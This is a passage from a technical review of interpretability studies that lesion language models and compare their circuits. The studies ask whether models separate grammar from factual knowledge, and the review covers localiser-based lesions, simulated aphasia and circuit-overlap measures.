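The larger lesion brought BLiMP scores close to the 50% expected from guessing, while random lesions of the same size lowered them by about 2 points. The models differed greatly in their sensitivity to lesions. Removing 46 units from Gemma 2B reduced its BLiMP score from 81% to 56%, but removing 163 units from Llama 3.1 lowered its score by only 2 points. After the 1% lesion, Mistral 7B continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool", whereas with random units removed it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog".

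The experiment does not show whether the lesions spared facts, because AlKhamissi and colleagues did not test factual recall. They tested mathematics and social reasoning only after lesioning other units, which they had selected for those abilities. They write that removing the language units leaves a model unable to understand its input, and so unable to do any task presented in words, whereas language and reasoning can be separated in the human brain. A model reduced to writing "foolfool" would fail to name the capital of France even if it still had the fact. A fairer test would use smaller lesions that leave a model able to understand a question and produce a sentence.

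The choice of units also limits what the lesion can show. Each unit is one position in the residual stream, and every earlier layer may have written to it. Zeroing the unit deletes all of those contributions, including any unrelated to language.

### Outlier units

Hanna and colleagues object that the localiser may have selected outlier units rather than a language network. Transformers contain a few of these units, with activations up to 20 times as large as those of other units in the same layer. Even storing these activations less precisely can ruin a model's performance. If the localiser selected them, zeroing them would have harmed the model's language along with its other abilities.

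The objection is plausible, but the $t$ statistic complicates it. Multiplying all of a unit's activations by 20 scales the numerator and denominator equally and leaves $t$ unchanged, so large activations alone won't get a unit selected. An outlier would also have to respond differently to sentences and non-words, though a small difference would be enough if it were consistent. Sentences and lists of non-words differ in so many ways that some outliers could easily meet this condition.

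Random lesions of the same size do little to rule this out. If five of Llama's 131,072 units were critical outliers, a random 1% lesion would miss all five about 95% of the time. The researchers also drew the random units from outside the language units, so the random lesions could not include any outlier that the localiser had selected. Gemma 2B's results hint at the problem. Its average BLiMP score was 81% after random lesions of 0.5% but only 72% after random lesions of 1%. Two harmless draws and one that hit a critical unit would produce that kind of drop.

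*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) provides a partial answer. Greta Tuckute worked on both this paper and the language-network study. In seven models, the researchers looked for units that responded differently to the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in each of BLiMP's 67 sets. When they searched two halves of a set separately, the halves shared between 63% and 95% of their selected units. When they repeated the search using only grammatical sentences, half of them randomly labelled "ungrammatical", the overlap was about 1%. If the method simply favoured large or highly variable units, it should have selected the same ones in both halves again.

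This shows that size alone did not determine the selection, but some of the selected units could still have been outliers. The contrast also differed from the one between sentences and non-words. The lesions by Han and colleagues are stronger evidence that language-specific parts exist, since losing a unit that everything depends on would have hurt reasoning as well as language. But Han and colleagues chose feed-forward neurons by their estimated effect on the model's answers, so their results don't validate the sentence localiser. Hanna and colleagues' explanation of the original lesions will remain unsettled until someone repeats those lesions with a comparison group of equally large units.

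### Localisers for mathematics and social reasoning

The same approach worked less well for other abilities. AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for units for demanding reasoning by contrasting hard sums with easy ones, and for social reasoning by contrasting stories about people with false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs or other records. They found signs of specialised units for demanding reasoning in three of ten models and for social reasoning in four. Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters showed no such signs for demanding reasoning. Removing its selected reasoning units lowered its score on a mathematics test from 48.8% to 39.8%, while removing random units lowered it to 39.4%.

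Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, extended this to eleven language models and five models that also accept images, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. They zeroed the 1% of units with the highest activation for a task and 15 random sets, and added the lowest 1% as a further comparison. Across three tests of social reasoning and three of mathematics, zeroing the highest units did not do significantly more damage than the controls. On one mathematics test, MATH, zeroing the lowest units did significantly more damage than zeroing the highest units or the random sets.

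That result seems paradoxical, because zeroing a unit that is already near zero changes almost nothing. The "lowest" units must therefore have had sizeable activations during the test. Their activations may have been strongly negative, or the units may have been active on the test questions but not on the simple sums used to select them. Low activation on a localiser is therefore poor evidence that a unit is unimportant.

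Jamaa and colleagues also tested each model's mathematics lesion on the social-reasoning tests. It lowered scores on all three tests more than the lesion selected for social reasoning did. Without this comparison, an experimenter who saw the social lesion lower the social scores might have concluded that its units were specialised for social reasoning. The localisers may have been too narrow, since one used only addition and subtraction and the other only ten stories of each kind. The tests also required models to write out their choice, so a lesion could have lowered the scores by making a model worse at following instructions. The results show that a contrast borrowed from neuroscience can select units with no special role in the task, but Jamaa and colleagues did not re-examine the sentence localiser, and their results do not refute the language-network study.

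### Controls for a lesion study

Random lesions should match the selected lesion in more than the number of units. To control for outlier activations, researchers can match each selected unit with a random unit from the same layer that has a similar typical activation. They can also compare lesions that move the residual stream equally far from its normal state. If the selected lesion still damages grammar more, general disruption is a less likely explanation.

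Kryvosheieva and colleagues show how much the comparison can depend on the replacement value. Zeroing the units they had selected for a grammatical phenomenon lowered accuracy on it by 7.6 points on average, while zeroing random units lowered it by 1.7. When they used a mean instead of zero, the drops were 7.9 and 5.8, so most of the gap between selected and random units disappeared. However, they used an unusual mean. They averaged over all units in all layers and gave every lesioned unit that one value, which was almost exactly zero in most of the models. An outlier unit with a normal activation of 20 would still have dropped to about 0, so the experiment does not rule out the kind of damage that mean replacement is supposed to prevent.

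Testing lesions of several sizes is useful because selectivity often falls as the damage grows. In the same study, zeroing 0.5% of units lowered scores by 5.3 points if the units were selected and 1.0 if they were random. At 5%, the losses were 15.2 and 12.7 points. Han and colleagues found a similar change in Qwen2.5. Removing the top 0.05% of neurons for a task lowered scores by 15.0 points on tasks in the same domain and 1.2 points on tasks in other domains, a ratio of 13 to 1. Removing the top 5% lowered them by 43.0 and 16.6 points, a ratio of less than 3 to 1. The extra neurons may be less specialised, or the larger lesion may have damaged components that all the tasks share. Larger lesions also help to expose self-repair, since they are more likely to include the back-up components.

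Some tests on held-out material, which researchers did not use to choose the lesion, are harder than others. Kryvosheieva and colleagues selected units using half of BLiMP's sentence pairs and tested the lesion on the other half, but the pairs come from templates, so both halves contain the same sentence patterns. Han and colleagues used a harder test, choosing neurons with one task and measuring the damage on another. To do the same for factual knowledge, researchers could select units using facts about capital cities and test the lesion on facts about which sports athletes play.

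Even a held-out test does not show whether the damage is selective. Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested each lesion only on the phenomenon they had used to choose it, so a lesion for subject-verb agreement might have harmed the rest of the model's grammar just as much. In Gemma, one unit was among those selected for 52 of the 67 phenomena. Gemma also had the largest average loss, 20.9 points, compared with 0.8 in DeepSeek. If most of Gemma's processing depends on a few units, that could explain both results.

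A second lesion with the opposite effect is the best safeguard against such general damage. Random lesions are not a substitute, because they usually do little harm to anything. Averaged over six models, Han and colleagues' language lesions lowered scores by 20.4 points on other language tasks and 0.5 points elsewhere. Their lesions for formal, physical and social reasoning lowered language scores by only 0.4 points on average, but lowered scores on other tasks in their own domains by 32.0, 16.0 and 7.9 points, respectively. (The social lesions' selectivity was not statistically significant.) Neither a few critical outliers nor the greater fragility of one set of tests would produce this crossover.

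It separates language from reasoning, however, not grammar from recalled facts. To show the second separation, researchers would need a lesion that lowers recall of facts they had not used to select it. The lesioned model would also have to write normal sentences and still answer "Paris" when the prompt states that Paris is the capital of France.

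## Scoring damaged models as if they were patients

Some researchers score deliberately damaged language models with tests based on those used for aphasia patients, often to see whether the damage can reproduce the disorder's two best-known forms. People with Broca's aphasia speak slowly and with effort, leave out grammatical words, and understand others fairly well. People with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but often make little sense, and they have trouble understanding speech. Both are disorders of language, so even a perfect simulation of both would separate one part of language from another rather than separate language from world knowledge.

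### Simulated Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Brains and Models*, lesioned OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its 16 layers has 64 small feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router picks eight of them for each token. The researchers damaged one expert at a time by overwriting its weights with random numbers. After each lesion, they tested the model's grammar on BLiMP and its grasp of sentence meaning. They measured the latter by correlating the model's ratings of how similar two sentences were with people's ratings. For each ability, they then ranked the experts by the loss each had caused and damaged the top-ranked ones together.

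Damaging the top 10% of the experts that mattered for grammar lowered the BLiMP score from 75.4% to 57.4%. Damaging the top 20% of those that mattered for meaning lowered the correlation from 0.57 to 0.09. When asked how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, the model with damaged grammar experts wrote of "a classic classic classic classic classic peanut butter and jelly sandwich", and the one with damaged meaning experts wrote "understand the process of a process". The group likened these answers to Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia.

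The samples are suggestive, but the group reported each lesion's score only on the kind of test they had used to choose it. A lesion that ruined both grammar and meaning would have produced the same scores. The effects probably overlap to some extent, because damaging 1,020 of the 1,024 experts lowered the grammar score at least slightly. That means at least 547 of the 551 experts that lowered the meaning score when damaged also lowered the grammar score. The group did exclude the four experts that ranked in the top 15 for both grammar and meaning.

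They also froze the damaged experts and retrained the rest. Training on everyday dialogues raised the grammar score to 65.4%, and training on BLiMP itself raised it to 98.9%, far above the undamaged model's score. The retrained model had presumably learned the patterns of the test, so its score is weak evidence that it recovered what the lesion destroyed.

In a second study, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, chose the components by using patients' speech. They trained copies of OLMoE and of OLMo, a similar model without experts, on 313 samples of speech from people with Broca's aphasia or 63 from people with Wernicke's. For each weight $\theta$ they added up

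$$I = \sum_{s} \left| g^{(s)}\, \theta^{(s)} \right|$$

over the training steps $s$, where the gradient $g$ measures how sensitive the model's error is to that weight. They summed these values within each expert, or each feed-forward neuron in OLMo, and lesioned up to 2% of the components, starting with the highest totals.

The lesioned models were scored on text-only items from the Western Aphasia Battery, a standard clinical test. The test combines scores for speech, comprehension, repetition and naming into one number out of 100, and clinicians diagnose aphasia below 93.8. The intact models scored about 94 to 95, just above that cutoff. Lesions chosen using patients' speech lowered the score more than random lesions of the same size. In OLMoE, the Wernicke lesions did more harm than the Broca lesions, while in OLMo the two had similar effects at the largest size.

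A single total score cannot distinguish opposite deficits. A patient who speaks fluent nonsense and one who speaks haltingly but sensibly could get the same total, and the OLMoE results would look the same if the Wernicke lesion were simply more severe. Wang and colleagues used a classifier to label text as more like Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia, and it assigned 80% to 95% of samples to the intended type. But those samples came from the models they had trained to imitate patients, not from the lesioned ones. Also, a component that matters for learning to imitate halting speech may not be one whose loss would cause it.

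### The Text Aphasia Battery

Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, ran a stricter test by scoring people and models on the same list of symptoms. They used five models with about 1 billion parameters each: the base and instruction-trained versions of Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2, and an instruction-trained Gemma 3. They damaged one layer at a time by setting a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the weights in one of its seven matrices to zero. Four of these matrices belong to attention. The query and key matrices determine which positions an attention head reads from, and the value and output matrices determine what it passes on. The other three, gate, up and down, make up the feed-forward block.

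Each lesioned model answered 20 prompts, which asked it to describe something, repeat a phrase, or answer a simple question about words or sentences. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then marked which of 21 symptoms each answer showed, such as invented words, missing endings or unclear meaning. The researchers had earlier checked this method against experts' judgements on 561 texts. They compared the 112,426 scored outputs with 6,000 responses from people, 1,000 for each of five types of aphasia and 1,000 from a control group.

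At least one symptom appeared in 56.8% of responses after attention lesions and 59.4% after feed-forward lesions. Many of these symptoms were not due to the lesions. On the open-ended prompts, symptoms of repetition, stock phrasing or straying off topic each appeared, on average, in 32.3% of responses from intact models and 33.4% from lesioned models. The models always output the most likely next token, which encourages repetition. However, subtracting the intact models' symptoms hardly changed the contrast between attention and feed-forward lesions.

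To compare the mix of symptoms, Roll and colleagues calculated the distance

$$\delta = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{21} (f_k - a_k)^2},$$

where $f_k$ and $a_k$ are the rates of symptom $k$ after matched feed-forward and attention lesions. It came to 3.73 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.45 to 5.66. That is about as large as the typical change from one level of damage to the next. When they zeroed whole matrices, the distance rose to 8.05 points.

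They describe feed-forward damage as producing vague, formulaic and off-topic text, and attention damage as disproportionately impairing phonology and fluency. In a text-only model, a phonological symptom is a malformed word, such as "kneec" for something that cuts. The first claim has some support, since unclear meaning was 2.72 points more common after feed-forward lesions. The second has little support. The only other difference that remained significant after correction for testing 21 symptoms was in false starts, a symptom of poor fluency, and these were also more common after feed-forward lesions, by 0.98 points.

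We can use the formula to check for opposite deficits. The eight largest differences the group lists all show more symptoms after feed-forward damage. Their squares add up to about 13.4, and the square of the total distance is about 13.9. The remainder is too small for any symptom to have been more common after attention lesions by as much as 0.8 points. Averaged over layers and levels of damage, feed-forward lesions therefore did slightly more harm of several kinds, and there was no sizeable deficit in the other direction. An opposite deficit in a particular layer could still disappear in the average.

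One explanation is that the feed-forward lesions were simply more disruptive. Roll and colleagues tried to rule this out by pairing attention and feed-forward lesions that changed the model's predictions and internal state by similar amounts. The paired profiles still differed by a median of 27 points, but each profile came from only 20 prompts. One changed answer shifts a symptom's rate by five points, so noise could explain much of that gap.

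Other checks support a real but faint difference. The group tried all 35 ways of splitting the seven matrices into groups of three and four, and the split between feed-forward and attention gave the largest difference, though a split that put the attention output matrix with the feed-forward matrices came close, at 3.27 points. They also trained a classifier to identify which kind of matrix a lesion had hit from that lesion's symptoms. On a model it had not seen, it was right about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A second AI grader, Gemma 4, found a gap of similar size on a sample of outputs, but its symptom differences were partly in the opposite direction from Gemini's. The existence of a difference is therefore better supported than the specific symptoms said to make it up.

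### Depth, size and the human comparison

The effect of a lesion also depended on its depth. Missing endings, missing grammatical words and very short sentences peaked after lesions to the earliest layers, and several symptoms of unclear or wrong meaning peaked in the first half of the model. Malformed words and false starts peaked about 60% of the way through. Lesions beyond about 70% had almost no effect. Roll and colleagues suggest that models may determine grammar and meaning in early layers and the details of wording in later ones. However, they scaled each symptom to its own peak, and the average phonological symptom appeared in only 0.2% of lesioned outputs, so the position of its peak is based on few examples.

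In a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, lesioning a single layer produced no detectable symptoms, so the group had to lesion several layers at once. Zeroing a quarter of the gate weights then caused repetition loops in 41% of responses, compared with 2% for the key weights, which is at most a single dissociation. A test of a 3-billion-parameter version also provides evidence against simply assigning meaning to feed-forward layers and grammar to attention. Zeroing three quarters of one early gate matrix lowered accuracy by 52.5 points on grammar and 30 points on meaning, while lesions to the key and up matrices had little effect.

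The lesioned models' symptoms were also unlike those of the people in the study.

| Symptom | People | Lesioned models |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning unclear | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |
| Off topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |

The tasks could explain part of the gap, since people's responses came from recorded interviews and stories, but a comparison restricted to longer narratives gave the same overall result. People's symptoms also tended to occur together. In the texts marked by experts, 33 pairs of symptoms were at least modestly associated in people, compared with only three in models. A rule for recognising classical syndromes matched 50 of the 306 human texts and none of the 255 model texts.

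Roll and colleagues did find some resemblance to particular syndromes. The closest match was between lesions to the key matrix and anomic aphasia, in which people mainly have trouble finding words, with a similarity of 0.81 on a scale where 1 is identical. But the same lesions had a similarity of 0.70 to the control group. The best matches for Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia were both feed-forward lesions, and neither was statistically significant. Some syndrome has to be the nearest to any given lesion, so being nearest doesn't by itself show that the two are alike.

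### Errors in naming pictures

Naming pictures allows a more direct comparison, because patients and models can do the same task. In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026) used LLaVA 1.6, which connects an image encoder to a 13-billion-parameter language model. They multiplied weights in one layer of the language model by random noise and varied the layer, the share of units affected and the amount of noise. They ran each of the resulting 4,000 settings with 50 random seeds.

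The study compared the damaged models' results with those of 278 people who had aphasia after a stroke and had taken the 175-picture Philadelphia Naming Test. Someone shown a picture of a cat may say "dog" (a semantic error), "mat" (a formal error, a real word that sounds similar) or an invented word, or may say nothing. For 97.8% of patients, a model run matched the patient's number of responses in at least six of seven categories, to within the amount that patients vary between two tests.

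The 97.8% figure uses the best of 200,000 runs for each patient. It fell to 55.8% with the median over seeds at the chosen setting. When the group tried only five randomly chosen settings per patient, 34.9% of patients had a match, compared with 25.8% when the category counts came from unrelated runs. The model's combinations of errors resemble those of patients more than chance would predict, but by much less than 97.8% suggests. In related work, *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (2026) uses brain scans from 301 people to relate such errors to the location of brain damage.

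A model could match a patient's totals while failing on different pictures. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients* (Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested whether 88 patients and LLaVA made the same kinds of error on the same pictures. The study tested a theory that speakers first select a word by its meaning and then assemble its sounds. LLaVA produces pieces of spelling and has no stage for assembling sounds, so the researchers predicted that its errors of meaning would occur on the same pictures as patients', but that errors depending on sound would not.

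| Response | Correlation across 175 pictures | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.50 | 0.37 to 0.61 |
| Unrelated word | 0.44 | 0.30 to 0.56 |
| No response | 0.42 | 0.29 to 0.54 |
| Related in both meaning and sound | 0.41 | 0.27 to 0.52 |
| Invented word resembling the target | 0.35 | 0.21 to 0.47 |
| Semantic error | 0.32 | 0.17 to 0.46 |
| Formal error | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.26 |
| Invented word unlike the target | 0.08 | −0.06 to 0.23 |

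Six of the eight categories, counting correct responses as a category, had significant correlations. The other two were the ones the group had assigned to the sound stage. One of these was formal errors, which were more than twice as common as semantic errors, so rarity does not explain why their correlation was not significant.

### Two missing correlations

The correlation for formal errors is not significant, but it may still not be zero. Its interval includes 0.2, and the same study counts a correlation of 0.21 as alignment for correct responses in a smaller version of LLaVA. The argument also requires the correlation to be lower for formal errors than for semantic errors. The two intervals overlap, and if the correlations are treated as independent, the difference is near the usual threshold for significance.

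Yang and colleagues stress that formal errors failed to align in all 50 random seeds. This shows that the model's behaviour is stable, but every seed used the same pictures and patients, so it does not reduce the uncertainty about other pictures or patients. They also report that the two sound categories stayed near zero at every depth, but the correlation for formal errors reached 0.27 at layer 19. With 175 pictures, a value that high would arise by chance about three times in ten thousand, so it would remain significant after correcting for the search across 40 layers.

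The group had already seen part of the predicted result. In their earlier study, from July, formal errors made up about 3.5% of the model's responses, averaged over layers, compared with 38% for patients who mainly made such errors. The group acknowledges this in the later paper and calls the earlier anomaly a prediction. The July study measured how often formal errors occurred, not which pictures caused them, so the new test could still add information, but the failure for formal errors was not very surprising. The failure for invented words unlike the target is more independent of the July result, because that study had grouped all invented words together. The group had made no firm prediction about invented words that resemble the target, which aligned, or about missing responses.

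The two papers also explain the failure differently. In July, Yang and colleagues wrote that noise readily produced invented words that sounded like the target, but that the model had difficulty finding real ones. In the later paper, they wrote that such models lack phonological encoding entirely. If the earlier account is right, the model has some of the phonological structure that must be absent for the later argument to hold.

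The biggest problem is that the pattern disappeared when the group ran the same model in a second software implementation. Only one or two categories then aligned, as in four smaller models, and most errors were unrelated words. The group attributes the difference to the software, not model size. It is still plausible that a model that writes words does not make the sound errors that people make when speaking. But the experiment only modestly supports two separate stages in people.

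The study also contains no pair of lesions with opposite effects. The group says its method does not require one, and cites a related analysis of LLaVA by Guan and colleagues that came closer to finding such a pair. In that analysis, damage to deep layers produced relatively more sound errors than meaning errors, but the opposite effect was not significant.

### Vague answers and lost facts

The two Broca and Wernicke simulations, the Text Aphasia Battery study and the two picture-naming studies did not test recall of facts, though some of their tasks draw on world knowledge. Roll and colleagues asked "Do you cut grass with an axe?", but they reported symptoms in the text of the answers, not whether the answers were right. Naming a stethoscope requires knowing what it is, but a model can also fail because it misreads the picture. Patients named the picture of a ball correctly 63% of the time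 and the noise-damaged LLaVA only 4%, apparently because its image encoder did not recognise the drawing.

Vague text after feed-forward lesions may not indicate lost knowledge, although patients with semantic dementia also fall back on words like "thing". In one example, Roll and colleagues disabled an up matrix in Gemma and prompted the model to describe a scene in which a boy is pushing a girl. The output was "She has a thing. The boy has a thing." The prompt had stated what the boy was doing, so answering did not require recalling a fact. Roll and colleagues warn against inferring a failure of word retrieval or word meaning from such text. They also trained simple classifiers to read information from the models' internal states. The classifiers' accuracy changed by less than 2% after lesions, although these were coarse tests.

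A lesion can make a model's text vague by making common words more likely. Roll and colleagues found signs of this when they measured the probabilities that lesioned models assigned to people's speech. Suppose an intact model, given "The capital of France is", scores "Paris" at 10, "the" at 7 and "Lyon" at 6. A lesion that raises the score of "the" to 12 makes the model continue with "the" and perhaps go on to produce only generalities. But "Paris" still scores 4 points higher than "Lyon", so the lesion hasn't erased the model's knowledge of the capital.

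Testing for symptoms in the wording could also lead to the reverse error, in which a damaged model passes as healthy. If a lesion removed facts but left fluency intact, the model might write "The capital of France is Lyon", which is clear, grammatical and on topic.

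## Comparing the circuits for grammar and for facts

A lesion can show that a model needs one part for a task, but the task may depend on many other parts. Hanna and colleagues therefore looked for circuits. A circuit is a small part of a model that is enough to reproduce its behaviour on one task, even when the rest of the model processes a different input. They found circuits for ten tasks, including verb agreement and naming capitals, and measured how similar the circuits were. This is the most direct test of whether a language model uses separate machinery for grammar and for facts.

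### From two prompts to a circuit

To find the circuit for "France, whose capital,", the researchers pair this clean prompt with a corrupted one, "Italy, whose capital,". They measure performance by the margin $m$, the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome".

Each component of a transformer reads the sum of everything that earlier components have added to the residual stream. Every component is therefore connected to every later one, and an experimenter can swap what a single connection carries. For example, a feed-forward layer can receive one attention head's output from a prompt about Italy and everything else from a prompt about France.

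Swapping the connections one at a time would take a separate run for each, so Hanna and colleagues estimated the effects. For a connection from component $u$ to component $v$, the estimate is

$$\hat{e}_{uv} = (z'_u - z_u) \cdot \nabla_v m,$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the France and Italy prompts, and $\nabla_v m$ is how steeply the margin changes with the input to $v$. If the two outputs differ by 2 units in a direction in which each unit lowers the margin by 1.5, the estimated effect is −3. The slope at the France prompt alone can be misleading, so the method averages it over several points between the two inputs.

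The researchers then rank all connections by the size of their estimated effect, whether it helps or harms the right answer. To test the top $n$ connections, they run the model on the France prompt but supply Italy values through all the others. The result is a score called faithfulness,

$$F = \frac{m_C - m_\varnothing}{m - m_\varnothing},$$

where $m_C$ is the margin with only those $n$ connections intact, $m$ is the normal margin on the France prompt, and $m_\varnothing$ is the margin on the Italy prompt.

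Suppose the margin is 6 for France and −6 for Italy. If a set of connections produces a margin of 3, its faithfulness is (3 + 6)/(6 + 6) = 0.75. A larger set might raise the margin to 4.5 and the faithfulness to 0.875. The circuit is the smallest set that reaches a faithfulness of 0.85 over 500 pairs of prompts.

Like any swap, this procedure finds only what differs between the two prompts, so the circuit can omit the parts of the model that process "whose capital". The model might therefore still need its grammar to name a capital, even if the circuits for grammar and capitals shared no connections.

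### Ten tasks in five models

Hanna and colleagues studied Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, Llama 3 with 8 billion, and 7-billion-parameter models from the Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families. These were the largest models their method could handle. The first five tasks in the table test formal competence and the other five test functional competence.

| Task | Clean prompt | Change in the corrupted prompt | Answers compared |
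|---|---|---|---|
| Verb agreement | The keys on the cabinet | "key" for "keys" | plural or singular verb |
| Pronoun gender | The heroine went home because | "hero" for "heroine" | she or he |
| "Never" and "ever" | The customer that the managers liked has | "No customer" for "The customer" | never or ever |
| Word meaning | Roses are a type of | "Diamonds" for "Roses" | flower or gem |
| Invented plurals | First, there was one trult. Now there are two | two trults, then one | trults or trult |
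| Recipients | Mary and John go shopping, then "John gave a bottle of milk to" | "Bob" for the second "John" | Mary or John |
| Contents of boxes | A list of boxes, then "Box F contains the" | a different item queried | apple or computer |
| Coloured objects | A list of objects, then "What color is the textbook?" | other objects and colours | orange or blue |
| Later years | The war lasted from the year 1842 to the year 18 | "1801" for "1842" | above 42 or not |
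| Capitals | France, whose capital, | "Italy" for "France" | Paris or Rome |

They also ran the capitals task in reverse, from city to country. All five models did well on verb agreement (92% to 98%) and capitals (93% to 97%). Some did much worse on the object-tracking tasks. OLMo got only 42% of the box questions right, so its circuit for that task may not explain much.

### Connections in common

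One measure of similarity is intersection over union, the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either:

$$\text{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

If grammar had a network of its own, the formal circuits should overlap heavily with one another and very little with the functional ones. Overlap is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number of distinct connections in the pair, so two circuits of 100 connections that share 20 have an overlap of 20/180, or 0.11. Hanna and colleagues found a median overlap of 0.15 between formal tasks, 0.11 between functional tasks, and 0.11 between formal and functional tasks. The difference is small, and the formal figure comes from only ten pairs of tasks.

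These low numbers do not mean that the circuits are almost entirely separate, because circuits of different sizes cannot reach an overlap of 1. The agreement circuit contains 0.71% of a model's connections on average and the one for coloured objects contains 3%, so their overlap would be only 0.24 even if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one. Two random circuits of these sizes would overlap by about 0.006. The circuits for the two nearly identical versions of the capitals task overlapped by 0.43, which is a more realistic ceiling than 1.

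The prompts for functional tasks are also written in language, so functional circuits might contain the formal ones. Hanna and colleagues found that large circuits tended to contain much of the smaller ones, whether formal or functional. They also tested Llama 3 on two tasks without sentences, simple sums and repeating the last of four random tokens. The circuits for these tasks overlapped with formal circuits by 0.09 on average, so the wording of the prompts is unlikely to explain the overlap.

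Every circuit contained all of the model's feed-forward layers. Nearly all the connections common to every task ran from one feed-forward layer to another, at all depths of the model. The researchers call this shared part the "MLP backbone". Even the small agreement circuit uses every feed-forward layer, which is evidence against a simple division with facts in the feed-forward layers and grammar in the attention heads. But a layer counts as part of a circuit if just one of its connections qualifies, so two tasks could use the same layer and rely on different neurons inside it.

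Hanna and colleagues say that this backbone accounts for most of the overlap. Their numbers don't support that very well, because excluding it lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10. The exclusion also removed at least half of each circuit. If every circuit had shared all of the excluded connections, every pair would have overlapped by at least 0.33 before the exclusion, so many of those connections can't have been common to all the tasks.

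### One task's circuit on another task

The second measure tests whether the circuit for one task can do another. For example, researchers can run the capitals task with France values only in the agreement circuit's connections, and compute faithfulness as before. Median faithfulness was 0.11 when both tasks were formal and 0.14 when both were functional. When one task was formal and the other functional, it was 0.01 in one direction and 0.05 in the other.

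Both cross-group medians are lower than both within-group medians. On each group's tasks, that group's circuits therefore did better than the other group's, as a double dissociation requires.

The scores are very low, however. In the example with margins of 6 and −6, a faithfulness of 0.14 corresponds to a margin of about −4.3, so a typical borrowed circuit would move the model slightly towards the right answer, but the model would still answer "Rome".

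Hanna and colleagues also grouped the tasks according to which circuits did them best. The five formal tasks formed one cluster, the tasks involving recipients, boxes, coloured objects and later years formed another, and the two capitals tasks formed a third. The formal cluster was clearer when the researchers built circuits from whole components or from single numbers in a component's output.

### Why the two measures disagree

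Overlap counts every connection equally. Suppose two circuits share 20 of their 100 connections. Each circuit may do the other's task fairly well if those 20 carry most of the relevant information for both tasks, but not if all 20 are minor. Two circuits can also share most of their connections and still fail on each other's tasks, because one missing connection can break a route that the task depends on.

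Low overlap can also arise because a model has many interchangeable routes for the same task. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of models that grade text, found that different tasks used many of the same components but connected them differently. It attributes the low overlap in larger models to this redundancy. Low overlap in connections is therefore weak evidence that two tasks use different machinery.

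Hanna and colleagues lean towards the borrowed-circuit measure because it reflects how much each connection matters. They would rather weight the overlap by each connection's effect, but their estimates are more reliable for the ranking of effects than for their size. They acknowledge that a circuit can score higher on the borrowed-circuit measure by leaving out connections that work against the right answer. In the published version, they conclude that formal tasks probably share a set of mechanisms, although a given task may not need all of them.

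That seems a reasonable reading of the clusters. It is a much weaker claim than saying that models have a single language network, and the low scores suggest that the shared mechanisms account for only a small part of the processing.

### The same comparison with arithmetic

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, applied the same method to five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They compared verb agreement, pronoun gender and word meaning with arithmetic, but did not test recall of facts. Their main results use the 2.5% of connections with the largest estimated effects. The table gives average faithfulness, calculated from their results for each model, and leaves out each circuit's score on its own task.

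| Model | Language circuits on language tasks | Arithmetic circuits on language tasks | Arithmetic circuits on arithmetic | Language circuits on arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 0.09 | −0.05 | 0.31 | 0.06 |

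Every model shows a crossover, and most of the differences are larger than the ones Hanna and colleagues found. The two arithmetic tasks are the same kind of sum written in digits and in words, so the arithmetic result is less impressive than it looks. The separation is also asymmetric. Arithmetic circuits were almost useless for language tasks in four of the five models, but language circuits recovered about a quarter of the performance on arithmetic in Llama and the Qwen models. That is a substantial share, since the arithmetic circuits themselves recovered only about 0.6 on their own tasks. When Kisako and colleagues required each circuit to recover 85% of performance, as in the earlier study, the two domains separated more clearly in the largest Qwen model.

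They also tested whether circuits just reflect the symbols in the prompt. In one task, the model had to write "2 * 1 + 3" in words without calculating the result. The circuit for this task had little in common with the circuit for calculating the same expression, so the circuits depended more on the task than on the symbols in the prompt.

### Other explanations for the clusters

The capitals cluster is the most direct evidence that the model separates facts from grammar. The model used largely different connections to get from France to Paris than to get from "keys" to "are". The capitals tasks also stood apart from the other functional tasks, but this does not count against the separation, because recalling a fact and keeping track of boxes are different abilities. Hanna and colleagues make the same point. Since most functional tasks require no recall, though, the medians for those tasks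 are weak evidence about facts.

Capitals are also only one kind of fact. The forward and reverse tasks use the same pairs of names, so they are hardly independent tests. The study does not show whether the capitals circuit would help a model name the sport an athlete plays. If it would not, the cluster might be a module for capitals or for geography, and there might be no circuit common to all world knowledge.

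The clusters might also reflect the operation each task requires. In the tasks with recipients, boxes and coloured objects, the model can copy the right answer from the prompt. To name a capital, it has to recall a word that isn't in the prompt, and in most of the grammar tasks it has to choose between two forms. The circuit for repeating random tokens, which is pure copying, overlapped slightly more with the circuits for the three copying tasks (and for word meaning) than with the rest.

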